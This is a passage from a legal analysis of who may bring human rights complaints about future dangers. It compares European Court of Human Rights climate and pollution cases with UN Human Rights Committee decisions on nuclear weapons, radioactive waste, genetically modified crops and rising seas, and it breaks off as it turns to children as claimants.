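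Judge Georgios Serghides, the dissenter on this point, would have applied the 2024 criteria. He argued that the case differed from ordinary pollution cases because the contamination was widespread, might affect several generations, did most harm to vulnerable people, and crossed borders through a complicated chain of effects, much as greenhouse gases do. He deliberately used the Grand Chamber's language about climate change. The comparison is convincing on time scale and complexity but less so on geography, because officials could define the affected area as 90 municipalities, which they could not do for global warming.

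Judge Frédéric Krenc agreed that the associations should lose. His reason was that the residents could apply for themselves, which had little to do with the subject matter of the case. They could do so because the Court had not asked them to prove a direct link between the pollution and their own illnesses, whereas the Swiss women had faced a much stricter test and needed an association. But Krenc objected to deciding such questions case by case and wanted clear guidelines. He also argued that wider access for associations would make legal action more effective, and that the Court should respect a national court's decision to grant an association standing.

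Sefkow-Werner adds that the Court justified the climate rule partly by the Aarhus Convention, which covers environmental matters generally. If that treaty helps an association complain about emissions, it is hard to see why it should not help one complain about dioxin. The Italian case also supports Krenc on effectiveness, because an association can continue a long case when its members fall ill or die. Residents with cancer, and families who had lost someone, applied in 2014 and waited more than ten years for a judgment that required the Court to work through decades of scientific studies.

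### Local dangers and global ones

The four main decisions compare as follows.

| Case | Danger | Individuals | Associations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *KlimaSeniorinnen* (April 2024) | Heat from global warming | Rejected | Admitted | Articles 8 and 6 violated |
| *Cannavacciuolo* (January 2025) | Waste in 90 municipalities | Admitted if resident there | Rejected | Article 2 violated |
| *Greenpeace Nordic* (October 2025) | Global warming from oil | Rejected | Admitted | No violation |
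| *Fliegenschnee* (December 2025) | Global warming from fossil fuels | Rejected | Left undecided | Inadmissible |

The Court can tell who is exposed to a local danger from where people live, and it lets residents complain but not their associations. Where someone lives proves very little when the danger is global, so the Court looks for exceptional individual harm, rarely finds it, and relies on associations to bring complaints instead. Only the residents of Campania obtained a ruling that a state had violated the right to life.

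Krenc's opinion explains this pattern most coherently, by reasoning that an association may apply when individuals realistically cannot. The majority gave that reason too, but it also relied on the subject of the complaint. The Norwegian judgment also suggests that the subject matters, because it describes *KlimaSeniorinnen* as having introduced a "new and special regime" for climate change.

In the cases so far, both reasons lead to the same result. They would conflict over a danger that threatened a whole country, had no particular location and was unrelated to the climate. Suppose a government negligently supervised a laboratory that handled a highly contagious virus. The staff and nearest neighbours might qualify as individual victims, but someone 300 km away, whom an epidemic would reach within weeks, could not easily distinguish her risk from anyone else's. An association should be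 able to complain for her on Krenc's reasoning, but the majority's wording would first require it to persuade the Court to recognise "special considerations" other than climate change. The Court found none in *Cannavacciuolo* and gave no guidance on what they might be. A complaint about AI would face the same obstacle.

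## Jurisdiction and domestic remedies in Duarte Agostinho

Even a person who meets the test for victims can complain only about a state that has jurisdiction over her. This would be a further obstacle for someone who feared an epidemic if the badly supervised laboratory stood in a neighbouring country. The leading ruling on this requirement is the European Court of Human Rights' *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024). The Grand Chamber delivered it on the same day as *KlimaSeniorinnen* and *Carême*. The six applicants lost on other grounds, and the judges left their victim status undecided.

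The applicants were Portuguese, born between 1999 and 2012, and lived in the Leiria district and near Lisbon. In summer 2017, forest fires killed more than sixty people less than an hour's drive from the home of three of them, the Duarte Agostinho siblings. Ash covered the family's garden, and one sibling missed several days of school because of the smoke. The applicants also described exhaustion and poor sleep during heatwaves, and fear for the families they hoped to have.

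In September 2020 the applicants brought their case against Portugal and 32 other states to the European Court of Human Rights, without first going to any national court. They argued that each state was adding to global warming through emissions on its territory, exports of fossil fuels, imports of goods whose production caused emissions, and its companies' activities overseas. They later withdrew the complaint against Ukraine because of the war, which left 31 states besides Portugal.

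### Control of an area or of a person

Portugal accepted that the six applicants were within its jurisdiction because they lived there. For the other states, the Court considered the exceptional grounds on which it has extended jurisdiction beyond a state's own territory:

- **Control of an area.** The state has effective control of foreign territory, usually after military action, through its own forces or a local administration that depends on it.
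- **Control of a person.** The state's agents exercise power over someone abroad, for example by holding him in custody. This ground also covers isolated acts of violence with an element of proximity, such as a beating, a shooting or a targeted killing.
- **Investigation of a death.** A state that opens a criminal investigation into a death abroad may owe the victim's relatives an effective one. This ground applies only to the duty to investigate.

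The applicants conceded that their case did not fit any of these. They relied instead on "special features", which the Court had considered in *H.F. and Others v. France* (2022). In that case, relatives of French women held with their children in Kurdish-run camps in Syria wanted France to bring them home. The Court accepted that France had jurisdiction over the complaint about the right to enter one's own country, partly because the women could not leave the camps without French help. But it held that France's ability to help did not give it jurisdiction over the complaint about ill-treatment in the camps, even assuming that only France could help.

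### Control over Convention interests

The applicants proposed a new ground, under which a state would have jurisdiction over people abroad if it controlled their "Convention interests", the interests the Convention protects. They argued that each state's emissions materially increased the danger to them, that governments had foreseen the effects for decades, and that Portugal alone could not protect them. They wanted to limit the new ground to people living in Convention states and to the duty to control emissions.

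The governments replied that this would base jurisdiction on cause and effect, an idea the Court had rejected in *Banković and Others v. Belgium and Others* (2001). They also denied controlling the applicants' interests, since together they produced less than 15% of global emissions.

The Court agreed with much of what the applicants said about climate change, but not that it established jurisdiction.

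| What the Court accepted | Why this did not establish jurisdiction |
|---|---|
| States have ultimate control over the activities on their territory that produce emissions | Jurisdiction requires control over the person, not over her interests |
| Emissions harm people abroad, through a complex chain of causes | A national decision's effect on someone abroad is not enough in itself |
| Each state bears a share of responsibility | Responsibility belongs to the merits, which the Court reaches only if the state has jurisdiction |
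| Climate change is "truly existential" for humankind | A state's duties, however serious the danger, do not bring people abroad within its jurisdiction |

The Court's main concern was that the new ground for jurisdiction would make the Convention's reach unforeseeable, because almost anyone harmed by climate change, anywhere in the world, could bring a claim against any Convention state. It considered it artificial to limit such claims to people in Europe, since the causes and effects of warming cross Europe's borders. Emissions also come from basic activities such as housing, transport and farming, so governments could become answerable to people worldwide for how they regulate these activities. The Court said this would turn the Convention into a "global climate-change treaty".

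The Court also held that its refusal created "no risk of a vacuum" in protection, because each state has its own share of responsibility, whatever other states do, and people under its jurisdiction can hold it to account for that share. It added that governments can address each other's climate responsibilities through the United Nations.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights accepted in an advisory opinion that a state has jurisdiction if it controls the source of the harm, and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child followed it in *Sacchi v. Argentina*. The Strasbourg Court said that both relied on a notion of jurisdiction that its own case law did not recognise.

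### People harmed from abroad

Ibrahim (2024), in *Extraterritorial Human Rights and Climate Change at the ECtHR*, objects that the Court developed its jurisdiction tests mainly in cases about military action overseas, and that these tests overlook harm a state causes abroad through activities on its own territory. As a result, a state has jurisdiction over a person its agent crosses a border to shoot, but not over the thousands of people there whom its lax regulation endangers.

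The claim that there is no vacuum is also more convincing for states than for the people at risk. Every Convention state can face a complaint from someone, but the six applicants can complain only about Portugal, which produced 0.14% of global emissions in 2018. Even complete success against Portugal would do almost nothing to lower summer temperatures there. Armando Rocha, in Verfassungsblog's *States’ Extraterritorial Jurisdiction for Climate-Related Impacts* (2024), points out that the emissions that cause harm abroad also cause harm at home, so complaints like the Swiss association's can address them. This argument works well for greenhouse gases, which warm the whole planet wherever they come from, but poorly for a factory whose smoke drifts over the border, because people in the factory's own country may have no reason to complain. It also gives people outside Europe no way to bring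 a complaint to the Strasbourg court.

The best defence of the ruling is that states did not agree to secure Convention rights for everyone in the world. The governments argued that the Court should not extend jurisdiction without their consent, and that complex climate policy belonged in international negotiations. The applicants sought duties that would affect entire economies, and parliaments answer to their own voters for such choices.

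But the argument from democracy can also support the applicants. The Court acknowledged that people harmed by emissions from abroad have no part in the emitting state's democratic process. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it let associations complain partly because the people whom climate change will affect most have little political influence. Portuguese teenagers have even less influence over German energy policy than over Portugal's, yet in *Duarte Agostinho* the Court did not treat this as a reason to hear their complaint against Germany.

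Corina Heri argues in Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* that the outcome was predictable but not inevitable, since the Court normally dismisses hopeless cases summarily instead of sending them to the Grand Chamber. She suggests that a new procedure might have let the Court admit this case without being flooded with others, much as it uses pilot judgments to handle large groups of similar cases. That could have kept the Court's workload manageable, but it would not have answered the objection that states would owe duties to an unlimited number of people.

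The Court has since maintained its position. In the European Court of Human Rights' *De Conto v. Italy and 32 Others*, one of the two Italian climate cases from May 2025, a committee examined the complaint only against Italy. According to Climate Case Chart's *De Conto v. Italy and 32 other States*, the applicant had offered no specific arguments about jurisdiction beyond a state's territory. A month later the Court was equally strict in a case unrelated to the climate, described in its *Inadmissibility decision concerning Italy* (2025). A rubber dinghy had left Libya with some 150 people on board, and the applicants complained that the rescue centre in Rome had endangered them by letting a Libyan ship take control of the operation. The Court held that the criteria for Italian jurisdiction were not met.

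### Why the applicants should have gone to the Portuguese courts

The complaint against Portugal failed because the applicants had not exhausted domestic remedies. Applicants have to exhaust only remedies that are available in practice, could directly put the situation right and offer reasonable prospects of success. The government must first show that such a remedy existed. The applicant must then show that she used it, that it would have been ineffective in her case, or that special circumstances excused her from using it. Doubts about whether a remedy would succeed do not excuse her from trying it unless it is obviously futile.

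The applicants argued that Portugal's constitution offered only broad provisions, untested on climate change, and that there was no time to test them. They considered it unreasonable to expect children and young people to sue in every country concerned. They also wanted the Strasbourg court to rule first, so that national courts would have guidance.

The Court found that Portugal offered a comprehensive system of remedies. Portuguese courts can directly enforce the constitutional right to a healthy environment and order the authorities to act. Claimants can seek compensation from the state, and those who cannot afford a lawyer can apply for legal aid. Portuguese law also allows an *actio popularis* to protect the environment. No Portuguese court had yet decided a climate case, but environmental lawsuits were common enough that the applicants should have tried the domestic courts first. The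 Court held that ruling before them would be contrary to subsidiarity, the principle that national authorities are primarily responsible for protecting Convention rights.

The remedies in Portugal were merely untested, whereas in *Cannavacciuolo* the Court found no effective remedy. Anyone who complains about a new kind of danger will usually also face untested remedies, since national courts will rarely have ruled on it before.

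The Court did not decide whether the applicants also had to sue in the other 31 countries, because it had already dismissed the complaints against them. The governments argued that living abroad does not excuse an applicant from using a state's courts. Even if the Court one day accepts jurisdiction over a danger that crosses borders, applicants may still have to sue in several foreign countries before they can apply to the Court.

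### How missing national findings affect victim status

The European Court of Human Rights left victim status undecided partly because it found "a significant lack of clarity" about the applicants' individual situations, which it attributed mainly to their failure to go to the national courts. National courts can examine the personal and local evidence that the high-intensity exposure test requires, and let the government contest it. The European Court is not a court of first instance and says it lacks the capacity to establish basic facts in large numbers of cases.

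The applicants submitted an expert report on their mental suffering. Bulgaria objected that its author had no qualifications in medicine or psychiatry and had interviewed some of the applicants remotely and in groups, and that the report contained no medical histories. No national judge had examined the report or these objections.

Going through the national courts may not be enough to solve this problem. A Portuguese claimant who brings an *actio popularis* does not have to prove any danger to herself, so she could get a judgment on climate policy with no findings about her own life. To prepare for Strasbourg, she should give the national court medical and local evidence even if national law does not require it.

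Four of the six applicants have since gone to the Portuguese courts. Kaminski (2025) reported in *‘Their determination is heroic’* that they had joined Último Recurso, a youth-led association that wanted Portugal to set tougher emissions targets. A first-instance court had dismissed the association's earlier lawsuit as "abstract, generic and obscure", but the Supreme Court allowed it to proceed. Aragão writes in *Recent developments and climate litigation in Portugal* that the claimants then added a long list of specific measures to their claim. The case was still pending at first instance in 2026, nine years after the fires.

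Such delays are a serious obstacle for someone who expects a disaster within a few years. The Portuguese government pointed out that its administrative courts can order interim measures and hear applications for urgent relief. An applicant who relied on urgency would have to explain why she had not tried these remedies.

### A danger that starts in another country

A person threatened from abroad can normally bring a case only against the state where she lives, and only about that state's own share of responsibility. If the threat comes from a laboratory across the border, she can complain in Strasbourg that her own government has failed to prepare for an epidemic or warn the public, but not that the neighbouring government neglects its inspections.

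Residents can bring claims against their own state over harm that begins abroad. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the applicants complained partly about "embedded emissions", which arise abroad in the production of goods that Swiss households import. Switzerland objected that these emissions were outside its jurisdiction. According to the European Court of Human Rights' climate factsheet, the Court dismissed the objection because the applicants lived in Switzerland, and treated the country's responsibility for the emissions as a question for the merits. By the same reasoning, residents could complain about how their own state regulates imported products, including foreign AI systems.

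A complaint against a foreign state could still succeed in some cases. The Court limited its ruling to climate change and expressly left aside more localised cross-border harm. A family living ten kilometres from a badly run foreign nuclear plant could argue that only a limited number of people are in danger, which would answer the concern about unlimited jurisdiction. But the foreign state would control the plant, not the family, so the Court would have to relax its requirement of control over the person.

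The family might also be able to sue in the foreign state's own courts. Rocha reads the ruling as leaving room for states to owe duties to people abroad that national courts can enforce, even if the Strasbourg court cannot. This seems optimistic, because the Court treats jurisdiction as a condition of any responsibility under the Convention. A foreigner who sues in a national court may nevertheless gain the right to a fair hearing there. In *Markovic and Others v. Italy*, relatives of people killed in NATO air strikes on Yugoslavia sued for damages in the Italian courts, and the Court held that Italy had jurisdiction over those proceedings.

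That protection covers the lawsuit but not necessarily the harm the claimant fears. In *Abdul Wahab Khan v. the United Kingdom* (2014), a Pakistani man living in Pakistan had challenged the withdrawal of his permission to stay in Britain. The Court held that bringing those proceedings did not give the United Kingdom jurisdiction over the ill-treatment he feared in Pakistan.

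## Potential victims at the UN Human Rights Committee

The UN Human Rights Committee, which is open to many people who cannot apply to the European Court of Human Rights, has dealt with complaints about radioactive waste, nuclear weapons, genetically modified crops and rising seas. The Optional Protocol does not define "victim", so the Committee has had to decide in its own cases who counts as one when a danger has not yet caused harm.

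### Wives and unmarried women in Mauritius

The UN Human Rights Committee often refers in later decisions to *Shirin Aumeeruddy-Cziffra and 19 other Mauritian women v. Mauritius* (1984), which it adopted in April 1981. Twenty women complained about two 1977 laws. Until then, foreigners married to Mauritians had been free to live in the country. The new laws took this right away from foreign husbands but not from foreign wives. A foreign husband now needed a residence permit, which the interior minister could refuse or cancel. The minister could also deport him, and no court could review the decision.

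The government objected that the women did not allege any specific act against a particular person. The Committee answered that a victim must be "actually affected", but that how concretely to interpret this requirement is "a matter of degree". Nobody can challenge a law in the abstract through an *actio popularis*. If the authorities have not yet applied the law to a woman's detriment, her risk of being affected must be "more than a theoretical possibility".

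The Committee found that the seventeen unmarried women were not victims, because the laws did not interfere with their family life and there was no evidence that any of them personally faced a risk of such interference. The three wives were victims even without a deportation order or a refused permit, because the laws had already made it uncertain how long they could keep living with their husbands. One of them, Shirin Aumeeruddy-Cziffra, was a member of the legislative assembly. Her husband had been waiting more than three years for a decision on his permit, and a refusal would have forced her to choose between living with him and continuing her political career. The Committee found that Mauritius had discriminated against the wives in their family life.

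Relying on the right to family life helped the wives, because insecurity can damage family life long before anyone is deported. The threat of deportation was therefore itself a present harm. This argument is harder to make about the right to life, which most of the later complainants invoked.

### Radioactive waste at Port Hope

Between 1945 and 1952, Eldorado Nuclear, a Canadian state company, dumped nuclear waste in Port Hope, an Ontario town of 10,000 people. Some residents unknowingly used material from the dumps to build their houses, and the contamination became known only in 1975. The authorities cleared about 400 places, but some 200,000 tons of waste stayed in the town at eight "temporary" sites, one of them about 100 yards from the public swimming pool.

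In April 1980, the chair of a local environmental group complained to the Committee that radiation above the approved safety levels threatened people's lives. She complained for herself and for the present and future generations of Port Hope, including 129 residents who had authorised her to act for them. Robb, in *International Environmental Law Reports*, reprints the decision, *E.H.P. v. Canada* (1982). The Committee considered that the complaint raised "serious issues" about the duty to protect life. It accepted her standing for herself and for the residents who had authorised her, so it did not have to decide whether anyone can complain for future generations. It treated her reference to future generations as an "expression of concern" that showed the importance of the matter.

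The Committee mentioned only the Port Hope residents who had authorised her. The Global Health and Human Rights Database's summary, which says the ruling gave her standing on behalf of the town's residents, is therefore too broad. Leading a group that campaigns for a town does not entitle someone to speak for everyone who lives there.

The complaint failed because she had not first gone to the Canadian courts. She had argued that they would require proof of injury, and that illness from low-level radiation takes a long time to appear. The Committee replied that she could have sued the owners of the sites and asked for an order to clear them. It added that she could now rely on the right to life in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which had come into force two years after she complained.

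This decision is weak authority for people who are exposed to a danger but not yet ill, although it looks encouraging for them. Canada had objected only to the claim for future generations and to the failure to use domestic remedies, so the Committee did not need to examine how much danger the waste posed to each resident, and it did not apply a test of probability or imminence.

### Cruise missiles at Woensdrecht

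The UN Human Rights Committee set out a test for victim status in *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993). In June 1984 the Dutch government agreed to accept 48 nuclear-armed cruise missiles at a base near Woensdrecht if arms control talks failed. Workers finished the base in November 1987. The following month the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on such weapons, and the missiles never arrived.

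After about 20,000 people lost a lawsuit against the government in the Dutch Supreme Court, 6,588 of them complained to the Committee. They argued that the base had made them a target from the day construction began. Using documents from the World Health Organization and the US Army, they estimated that fallout from a single missile would kill 55% of the people in an area of 120 square kilometres. They also relied on *Soering* to argue that a state violates people's rights by putting them at real risk of harm, even if the harm never happens.

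The government called the complaint an *actio popularis*. The applicants' lawyer replied that if a large number of victims counted against them, the Covenant would be useless against large-scale violations. The Committee agreed with him on this point and held that any number of people may complain, provided that each one is a victim. Each must show one of two things:

1. **Actual impairment.** "[A]n act or an omission of a State party has already adversely affected" the person's enjoyment of the right.
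2. **Imminent impairment.** The state's conduct is about to have that effect, which the person can show "for example on the basis of existing law" or from what courts or officials have decided or usually do.

The words "for example" leave room for other ways of showing that harm is imminent. The violation must also be "specific to each of them". The Committee found that neither the preparations at Woensdrecht nor the other nuclear weapons in the Netherlands had put the applicants in this position.

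The Committee gave almost no reasons for its decision. The cancelled deployment cannot be the whole explanation, since the applicants also complained about weapons that they said were already in the country, including those carried by F-16 aircraft. They could also point to an administrative decision, because the government had signed a treaty and built a base. They seem to have failed because they faced no imminent prospect of death. An attack on Woensdrecht would have required a war and an enemy's decision to strike, whereas the Mauritian laws had made the wives' family life insecure without any further event. An existing law or decision therefore seems to help an applicant only if it leads fairly directly to the harm.

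The Committee also remarked that its procedure "was not designed for conducting public debate over matters of public policy", such as disarmament. The European Court had the same concern about judges reviewing general policy when it decided its climate cases. Unlike the Court, the Committee did not treat the size of the affected group as a sign of this problem.

### Nuclear tests in the Pacific

In July 1995, three residents of Tahiti complained to the Committee about that year's French tests, and two of them also applied to the European Commission of Human Rights in Strasbourg. In August, Noël Tauira withdrew from the Committee's case and continued in Strasbourg, where he later lost, while Vaihere Bordes withdrew from the Strasbourg case and continued before the Committee with John Temeharo. France objected that its reservation barred the Committee from considering a matter that the Commission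 had already examined. The Committee held that it did not need to decide whether the reservation applied, because the applicants in the two cases were not identical. People exposed to the same danger can therefore sometimes have it examined by both bodies if different people apply to each.

Bordes and Temeharo wanted the Committee to ask France not to hold nuclear tests until an independent commission had found them safe. The Committee twice declined to grant this interim protection, and France exploded six devices underground between September 1995 and early 1996. The applicants feared cancer and contaminated fish. Their lawyer conceded that it was too early to measure the contamination and that cancers might take 10 to 30 years to develop. France replied that the level of radioactive caesium-137 in French Polynesia was a third of that in France.

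In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), the UN Human Rights Committee required the applicants to show either an adverse effect that had already occurred or "a real threat of such result". It held that they had not substantiated their claim to be victims. The Committee probably did not mean to relax the test, even though a "real threat" sounds easier to prove than an imminent effect. It cited the missile case as its authority, wrote of an "imminent threat" in the next paragraph, and returned to the 1993 wording in 2006.

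They had also warned that the explosions would fracture the atolls and make an accident of "catastrophic proportions" more likely. The Committee called this claim "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and said it could not establish whether it was correct. The European Commission had handled the same dispute similarly seven months earlier.

The applicants' lawyer argued that an arguable case was enough for admissibility and that the Committee should evaluate the danger at the merits stage. Her argument was reasonable, because the Committee stopped at admissibility on the ground that experts disagreed about the danger, and such disagreement is a reason to examine the evidence more fully. Admittedly, the Committee decides on the parties' written submissions, so it might have been no better able to settle a question of geology at the merits stage. But it could have asked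 whether France had investigated the danger properly, which does not require settling the science. The applicants complained that there had been no independent international investigation, and France replied that it had let several outside missions visit the site.

### A government's view that nuclear weapons may be lawful

In 2005, more than 2,000 Dutch citizens complained to the Committee about their government's legal position that the use of nuclear weapons could be lawful. They had sued in the Dutch courts with the Association of Lawyers for Peace, but only individuals brought the complaint to the Committee. The Dutch Supreme Court had dismissed the lawsuit in 2001, partly because it saw no realistic threat that anyone would use the weapons. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar complaint in 2002. The Committee could still consider the 2005 complaint because the Netherlands,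 unlike France, has no reservation excluding matters that another international body has already considered.

In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), the applicants argued that imminence must mean something different when the danger is nuclear destruction, and they urged the UN Human Rights Committee to reconsider its approach. The Committee repeated the 1993 test and found that the state's stance had not created an existing or imminent violation specific to each of them. It did not respond to the argument about imminence.

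A strict requirement of imminence can prevent people from complaining about a sudden catastrophe during the only period when a ruling could help them. The Committee took more than two years to declare the cruise missile complaint inadmissible, after the applicants had spent years in the Dutch courts. If an attack were imminent in the ordinary sense, a complaint would come too late for anything except a request for interim measures. But if the mere existence of nuclear weapons were enough to establish victim status, everyone in a NATO country would permanently be a victim of its defence policy, and the Committee's eighteen human rights experts would have to assess military strategy. The Committee could have looked for a middle position, for instance by requiring less imminence where the harm would be irreversible and the state could not show that it had adequate safeguards, but it has not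 done so in any of the nuclear cases.

The Committee decided against Bordes and Temeharo even though it accepts that the danger is serious. In General Comment 14 of 1984, part of a series on how it interprets the Covenant, it placed nuclear weapons "among the greatest threats to the right to life which confront mankind today". It repeated this sentence at the end of its decision. Evidently, the seriousness of a threat is not enough if the threat is not imminent or does not affect the complainant personally.

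### A field of modified maize

In April 2000 the French agriculture minister authorised the company Biogemma to grow genetically modified maize in an open-field trial. In August 2001 about 200 demonstrators, including André Brun, destroyed a plot of modified maize at Cléon d'Andran. An appeal court gave Brun a suspended prison sentence of two months and a fine of €300.

Brun told the Committee that nobody knew the long-term risks of such crops to health and the environment. He invoked the precautionary principle, under which a state should act against a possible serious danger before scientists are certain of it. He argued that he had destroyed the maize out of necessity because the state had failed to act. France answered that he had not claimed any effect on his own health or surroundings.

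In *André Brun v. France* (2006), the UN Human Rights Committee applied the same test as in the nuclear cases and found neither an actual violation of Brun's rights to life and private life nor an imminent threat of one. The case lacked any connection between the modified maize and Brun himself. He tried to show one by arguing that he was convicted because France lacked legislation on modified crops, but the Committee considered only the dangers he attributed to the crops. It also did not say whether the precautionary principle could affect the burden of proof. In practice Brun bore that burden, although his whole complaint was that the evidence did not yet exist.

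In *E.C.W. v. The Netherlands* (1993), a man convicted over a protest against cruise missiles argued that Dutch military strategy violated the Covenant and that the courts should therefore not have convicted him. The UN Human Rights Committee cited its decision in the earlier missile case and declared this complaint inadmissible too. A conviction does not make a protester a victim of the danger he was protesting against, even though it affects him individually.

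An organic farmer with a field beside the trial plot would have been a better applicant than Brun. If tests had found modified maize in her harvest, she could have shown an effect that had already occurred. But she would have had difficulty finding a right that this violated, because the Covenant does not protect property.

### Islanders threatened by the sea

The Committee has been more receptive to people from low-lying islands. Ioane Teitiota, from the Pacific state of Kiribati, asked New Zealand for refugee status because of the rising sea. New Zealand refused and removed him in 2015. In *Teitiota v. New Zealand*, the Committee accepted him as a victim but found no violation. His position was similar to Soering's, since a government had decided his case individually and sent him to a place he considered dangerous. He also complained of conditions he would face immediately, such as a shortage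 of drinking water, as well as the future loss of the islands.

In *Billy v. Australia*, eight adults from four islands in the Torres Strait complained, for themselves and six of their children, that Australia had failed to cut emissions and to protect the islands. The UN Human Rights Committee adopted its ruling, *Views adopted by the Committee under article 5 (4)* (2022), in July of that year.

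The islanders described damage that had already happened. The sea around them had risen by about 6 mm a year between 1993 and 2010, nearly twice the global average. The village on Boigu flooded every year. Masig was losing about a metre of land annually, and a tidal surge there had destroyed family graves and scattered the remains. Salt water had ruined gardens, and crayfish, an important source of food and income, had disappeared from areas of bleached coral.

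Australia argued that the complainants did not meet the Committee's own test for victim status. It denied that they faced any current or imminent violation, relied on *Teitiota* to argue that the risk had not yet materialised, and said that nobody could trace the effects of climate change to its conduct. The Committee still accepted them as victims. It considered them extremely vulnerable to severe disruption from climate change and held that the risk to their rights was more than a theoretical possibility. It did not require them to prove, at this stage, how much of the damage Australia had caused.

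Several differences explain why the islanders passed a test that the opponents of the missiles had failed:

- **Harm had begun.** The islanders could satisfy the first part of the test with flooded houses and lost land. The Dutch applicants had only a fear of what might happen.
- **No further decision was needed.** The sea would go on rising unless somebody acted. A nuclear attack would happen only if somebody chose to launch one.
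- **The danger was local.** Each islander could describe what was happening on her own island. The Dutch applicants said they could provide individual statements, but the risk of nuclear war was much the same for all of them.
- **Officials had confirmed the danger.** The Torres Strait Regional Authority, a government body, had itself warned that large rises in sea level could make several islands uninhabitable.

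The first difference is probably the most important. If so, *Billy* helps people already facing a gradual disaster, but not those who fear a sudden one. An islander would have a harder case if her home was still dry but scientists expected her to lose it in thirty years. She could show that the harm was likely, but might struggle to show that it was imminent.

The Committee accepted the islanders as victims but did not find that Australia had violated their right to life. The Australian Government records adverse findings only under Article 17, which protects private and family life, and Article 27, which protects the culture of minorities. On Article 6, the right to life, the Committee reasoned that Australia still had time to protect the islanders or, if necessary, relocate them. The Committee reads Article 6 to cover reasonably foreseeable threats to life even if nobody dies, so the state's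 duty begins well before the harm. But a complainant may find it difficult to prove a breach while the authorities still have time to act.

### How the Committee's test compares with the European one

| | European Court | UN Human Rights Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that has not yet occurred | Only in highly exceptional circumstances, with "reasonable and convincing evidence" | Must be imminent and specific to the applicant |
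| Individuals in climate cases | High-intensity exposure and a pressing need for protection | The same test as in other cases |
| Associations | May bring climate cases for others if they meet the 2024 criteria | Cannot complain in their own name |
| Result | Binding judgment | Non-binding views |

The two tests are about equally hard to meet for someone who fears a future event, and both bodies rejected the complaints about the French nuclear tests. The tests differ more for people whom climate change has already harmed, such as the three Swiss women whose quality of life had suffered in heatwaves. The Committee's test requires that the state's act or omission has already adversely affected the applicant, but the applicant doesn't separately have to show a pressing need for individual protection. The three women would have had a reasonable argument under this test if Switzerland had joined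 the Protocol.

The Committee might still have rejected them. The islanders were unusually exposed and depended on local natural resources for which they had no substitute. An application from a healthy person in a rich city would better show whether the Committee sets a lower threshold or has just had stronger applicants.

The Committee is stricter about representation, because every person in a complaint to it must be a victim. An organisation can still find applicants, pay for lawyers and collect evidence. The environmental law charity ClientEarth represented the islanders, and the woman from Port Hope acted for those who had authorised her. But if the individuals are not victims, an organisation cannot continue without them, although Greenpeace Nordic could do so in the Norwegian case.

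The requirement to try the national courts first can be easier to meet before the Committee if national law clearly offers no remedy. The islanders went directly to the Committee, which accepted that they had no reasonable prospect of success in Australia because its High Court had held that state bodies owe no duty of care for failing to regulate environmental harm. Neither the Portuguese applicants in *Duarte Agostinho* nor the woman from Port Hope could point to a ruling like that.

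A successful complainant depends on the government's willingness to cooperate, because the Committee's views do not bind states. Mauritius cooperated. It wrote to the Committee in June 1983 about the laws on foreign husbands, and the Committee later listed its reply as satisfactory. But changing two immigration laws is far easier for a government than building sea walls or giving up nuclear weapons.

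## Children and future generations as claimants

The Torres Strait complaint included six children, who will live with the rising sea for longer than their parents. People often describe such cases as brought for future generations, a phrase that covers claimants in very different legal positions. A living child can be a victim under the ordinary rules, and her age matters only because it may increase the danger to her. A living person who sues for the unborn must explain what entitles her to represent them. The unborn have a claim of their own only if the law protects people who do not exist yet.

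### Sixteen children and five states

Children have their own complaint procedure at the UN, under an optional protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child. In September 2019, sixteen children from twelve countries, including the Swedish activist Greta Thunberg, used it to complain about Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. They argued that each state was violating their rights to life and health by failing to prevent climate change. The Committee on the Rights of the Child gave its reasoning in the Argentine case, *Sacchi v. Argentina*, in *Decision adopted by the Committee under the Optional Protocol* (2021).

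Only Chiara Sacchi was Argentine, so the Committee had to decide whether Argentina had jurisdiction over the other fifteen. It followed the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose approach the European Court later rejected in *Duarte Agostinho*. A state has jurisdiction over a child abroad on these conditions:

1. **Control.** The state effectively controls the sources of the emissions, for instance because it can regulate them.
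2. **Causation.** There is a causal link between its acts or omissions and the harm to the child.
3. **Foreseeability.** The state could reasonably have foreseen the harm at the time.
4. **Significance.** The harm is more than merely detectable, though it need not be "serious" or "substantial".

Argentina met these conditions. It had signed the UN climate convention in 1992, and it was still responsible for its own share of global warming even though other countries also cause it. Verfassungsblog notes that the Committee later repeated this approach to jurisdiction in its General Comment No. 26.

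The Committee also accepted all sixteen children as victims. Smoke from Californian wildfires had aggravated Alexandria Villaseñor's asthma and put her in hospital. Deborah Adegbile, who lived in Lagos, said she caught malaria several times a year. Sacchi described a windstorm in her neighbourhood, power cuts that disrupted her schoolwork, and hailstones the size of golf balls. Argentina objected that she had submitted no evidence for this. The Committee held that the children had established "prima facie" (at first sight) that they had personally experienced real and significant harm, without assessing them one by one. It added that climate change particularly affects children, partly because it may affect them throughout their lives.

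This test is much easier to meet than the one the European Court applied to the Swiss women, but it offers limited help with future dangers, because the children in *Sacchi* said they had already suffered harm, and their age made that harm more serious. A healthy twelve-year-old who fears a disaster in 2050 but has not yet been harmed could not confidently rely on the decision.

The complaint in *Sacchi v. Argentina* failed because the children had not gone to the Argentine courts. They argued that a procedural defence would stop the fifteen foreigners among them, who neither lived nor owned property in Argentina, from suing there. They also feared long delays, citing a toxic spill lawsuit still undecided by the Supreme Court after more than eight years. David Boyd and John Knox, the current and former UN special rapporteurs on human rights and the environment, supported them. According to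 ASIL's *The CRC Decision in Sacchi v. Argentina*, the two experts pointed out that national courts cannot order other states to cooperate. The Committee replied that doubts about a remedy do not excuse people from trying it, and that the children had given no example of an Argentine court turning away a foreigner in a similar case.

The Committee did not address what was probably the children's best argument. Under rules drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, someone harmed by pollution from another country does not have to use that country's courts if she has no voluntary connection with it. A child in the Marshall Islands never chose any connection with Argentina. Argentina offered free legal aid and charged court fees of less than 50 US cents, but the children would also have had to sue in four other countries.

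### Whether youth is enough

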